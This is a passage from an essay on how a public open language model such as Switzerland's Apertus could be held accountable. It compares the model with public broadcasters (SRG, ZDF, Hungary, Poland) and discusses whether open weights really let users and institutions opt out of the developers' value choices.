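Many democracies already fund a public broadcaster that reports on politics without taking orders from politicians. Switzerland's broadcaster, SRG, has most of the governance arrangements that a national model would need. The federal government gives it a licence that sets out its duties. A viewer who thinks a programme was unfair can complain to an ombudsman and then to an independent complaints authority. People who aren't personally affected can also complain if 20 others support them. The authority can require SRG to fix the problem and report what it has done to prevent another, and its decisions can be appealed to the Federal Supreme Court. Voters also have a say over the funding, and in 2018, 71.6% of them rejected a proposal to abolish the licence fee.

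This closely fits Bovens's definition of accountability, because SRG has to justify a particular programme to a particular body afterwards and faces consequences if it can't. The same could work for Apertus if the charter became a published mandate and the institutes had to answer complaints that the model had broken it.

Complaints about a chatbot are harder to judge than complaints about a television programme, because a model may answer the same question differently each time. The complaints body would need to know the model's version, the system prompt and the exact question, and then ask that question many times. Suppose someone complains that Apertus takes sides on same-sex marriage, contrary to clause 3.7. If the body asks 100 times and the model takes a side in 30 answers, the true rate is probably between 20% and 40%. The mandate would have to set the highest acceptable rate. The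 body would also have to repeat the test in each national language, since Barmettler found that a model can advise German and Romansh speakers quite differently. If the body upheld the complaint, the operator could change the system prompt the same day, and the developers could change the weights in the next version.

The body would also need auditors who examine more than its finances. Outsiders already do some of this on their own initiative. In January 2026 the AI Accountability Lab, a research group in Dublin, evaluated the public summary of Apertus's training data, scoring its sections on qualities such as clarity, completeness and correctness. Such a group can embarrass the developers but can't order them to do anything. The audit body that the citizens' assembly proposed might have that power.

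Appointments are the weak point of this model. In 2009 politicians on a supervisory board of the German broadcaster ZDF blocked a new contract for its editor-in-chief. In 2014 Germany's constitutional court limited politicians and other representatives of the state to a third of the seats on such boards. Requiring a large majority for appointments is not enough either. Members of Hungary's Media Council need the votes of two-thirds of parliament, but the alliance that set up the council in 2010 had just won two-thirds of the seats, so it could fill the council alone, and did.

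Poland's public broadcasters are the most relevant example for a model with national values. After the Law and Justice party won the 2015 election, it passed a law that ended the terms of the broadcasters' managers and let a minister choose their successors. International observers of the 2020 presidential election reported that public television had campaigned for the incumbent and portrayed his main challenger as a threat to Polish values. The opposition won power in 2023 and used the state's rights as owner of the companies to dismiss the managers. Even some lawyers who disliked the old management doubted that this was legal. Once a government has captured such a body, freeing it is hard without another questionable intervention.

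A model would be easier to capture than a television station. The Polish government needed hundreds of journalists to cooperate, and some of them resigned or complained in public. One engineer could change a paragraph of a chatbot's system prompt in an afternoon. But changes to a model would also be easier to check. Anyone with the weights of two versions can ask both the same 500 questions and publish the differences, while viewers can't rerun last year's news with this year's editor. For this to work, the official service would also have to publish its system prompt.

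For countries with independent courts and a free press, an arm's-length body still looks like the best of these options. Researchers could draft the principles and a citizens' assembly could debate the contested ones, while the body approved the result and heard complaints. Its members should serve long, staggered terms, and politicians should hold few of the seats. Its budget should cover several years so that a minister can't cut its funding over one bad answer from the model. Such a body would be of little use in Abu Dhabi, where the same family would appoint both its members and the judges.

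A more modest version may grow out of the existing projects. Sanders and Schneier report that people around Apertus have founded a cooperative, the Swiss Public Inference Utility, to work with the research team. Members of a Swiss cooperative have one vote each, however much they paid to join. If ordinary users could join and the cooperative ran a chatbot, they could vote on the chatbot's system prompt, but they would have no formal power over the weights.

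### Who can leave

Some supporters of open models would say that none of these arrangements are necessary. If the weights are public, anyone who dislikes the model's values can retrain it or use another one, so nobody has to accept the developers' choices. At its best, this is an argument about freedom and not just convenience. A gay rights group can change how the model answers questions about marriage and publish the result without winning a vote, lobbying a minister or persuading a complaints body, even if 90% of the country disapproves.

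Institutions with engineers do use this freedom, as AI Singapore did when it adapted the Swiss model Apertus. But Lavrovsky's slides list 65 "quantizations" and 45 "finetunes" of Apertus, which suggests that most of its derivatives have much the same values as the original. A quantised model is a compressed copy that needs less memory and should answer much as before. Only the fine-tuned versions have had further training that could change their values, and many probably aim at skills such as medicine or a particular language.

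The hardware is one obstacle. The smaller Apertus model takes up 16 gigabytes and the larger one 140, at two bytes for each parameter. Compression can reduce the smaller model to about 4 gigabytes, which an ordinary laptop can handle. Changing a model takes more, because the computer also has to keep track of how it is adjusting each weight. Standard methods need about 16 bytes per parameter:

$$8 \times 10^{9} \times 16 \text{ bytes} = 128 \text{ gigabytes}$$

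The figure for the larger model is over 1,100 gigabytes, far beyond anything people have at home. But a determined amateur can adapt the smaller model on a single good graphics card by leaving the original weights alone and training a small set of extra ones. They also need suitable example answers and a way to test the results, and most people who are annoyed by a chatbot have none of these.

Leaving may also have to be repeated when a new version comes out. A group that retrained the first version of Apertus didn't get the image understanding or better reasoning of version 1.5, and would have to retrain the new version to combine those improvements with its own changes. It would also have to accept the developers' terms again. According to the organisers of Hack Apertus, a series of programming events, people must log in and agree to conditions before they can download version 1.5. The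 option is even rarer for countries. Joshua Tan of Public AI told Sanders and Schneier that he doubts most countries have the capacity or the interest to build a large model with their own resources.

The economist Albert Hirschman observed that members of a declining organisation can leave, which he called exit, or stay and complain, which he called voice. He noticed that easy exit can weaken voice, because those who care most about quality tend to leave first. That could happen with open models. If the Swiss organisations with the skills to criticise the Apertus charter each train a private version instead, the developers will hear fewer objections, and everybody else will keep using the official one.

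Some people can't switch models because they don't choose which one is used. The canton of Ticino is introducing Apertus to translate administrative documents, and Swissinfo reports that the canton's migration office benefits most. EPFL's *Apertus powers in-house AI translation for Ticino* describes a closed system that keeps sensitive data under the canton's control and handles languages such as Romanian and Ukrainian. For an office with confidential files, this is much better than sending them to a foreign company. But a Ukrainian applicant can't ask the office to use a different model, and may not know that the office uses a model at all.

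Values can matter even in translation. The Ukrainian word *cholovik* means both "man" and "husband". If a male applicant writes about his husband, a model trained on few texts about men married to men may translate the word as "man". Nobody has reported such an error in Ticino, but if one occurred, an official deciding whether a couple belongs together would read the wrong word. The applicant could download Apertus and train it to translate the word correctly, but that wouldn't fix the office's copy.

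Lavrovsky lists further pilots in public institutions, including one connected with Switzerland's highest court, and South Korea plans a national chatbot service. As more offices adopt these models, fewer of the people affected will have chosen the model themselves. Their protection is a right against the office, which should tell them when a model has handled their documents and which version it was, and have a person check the result if they object.
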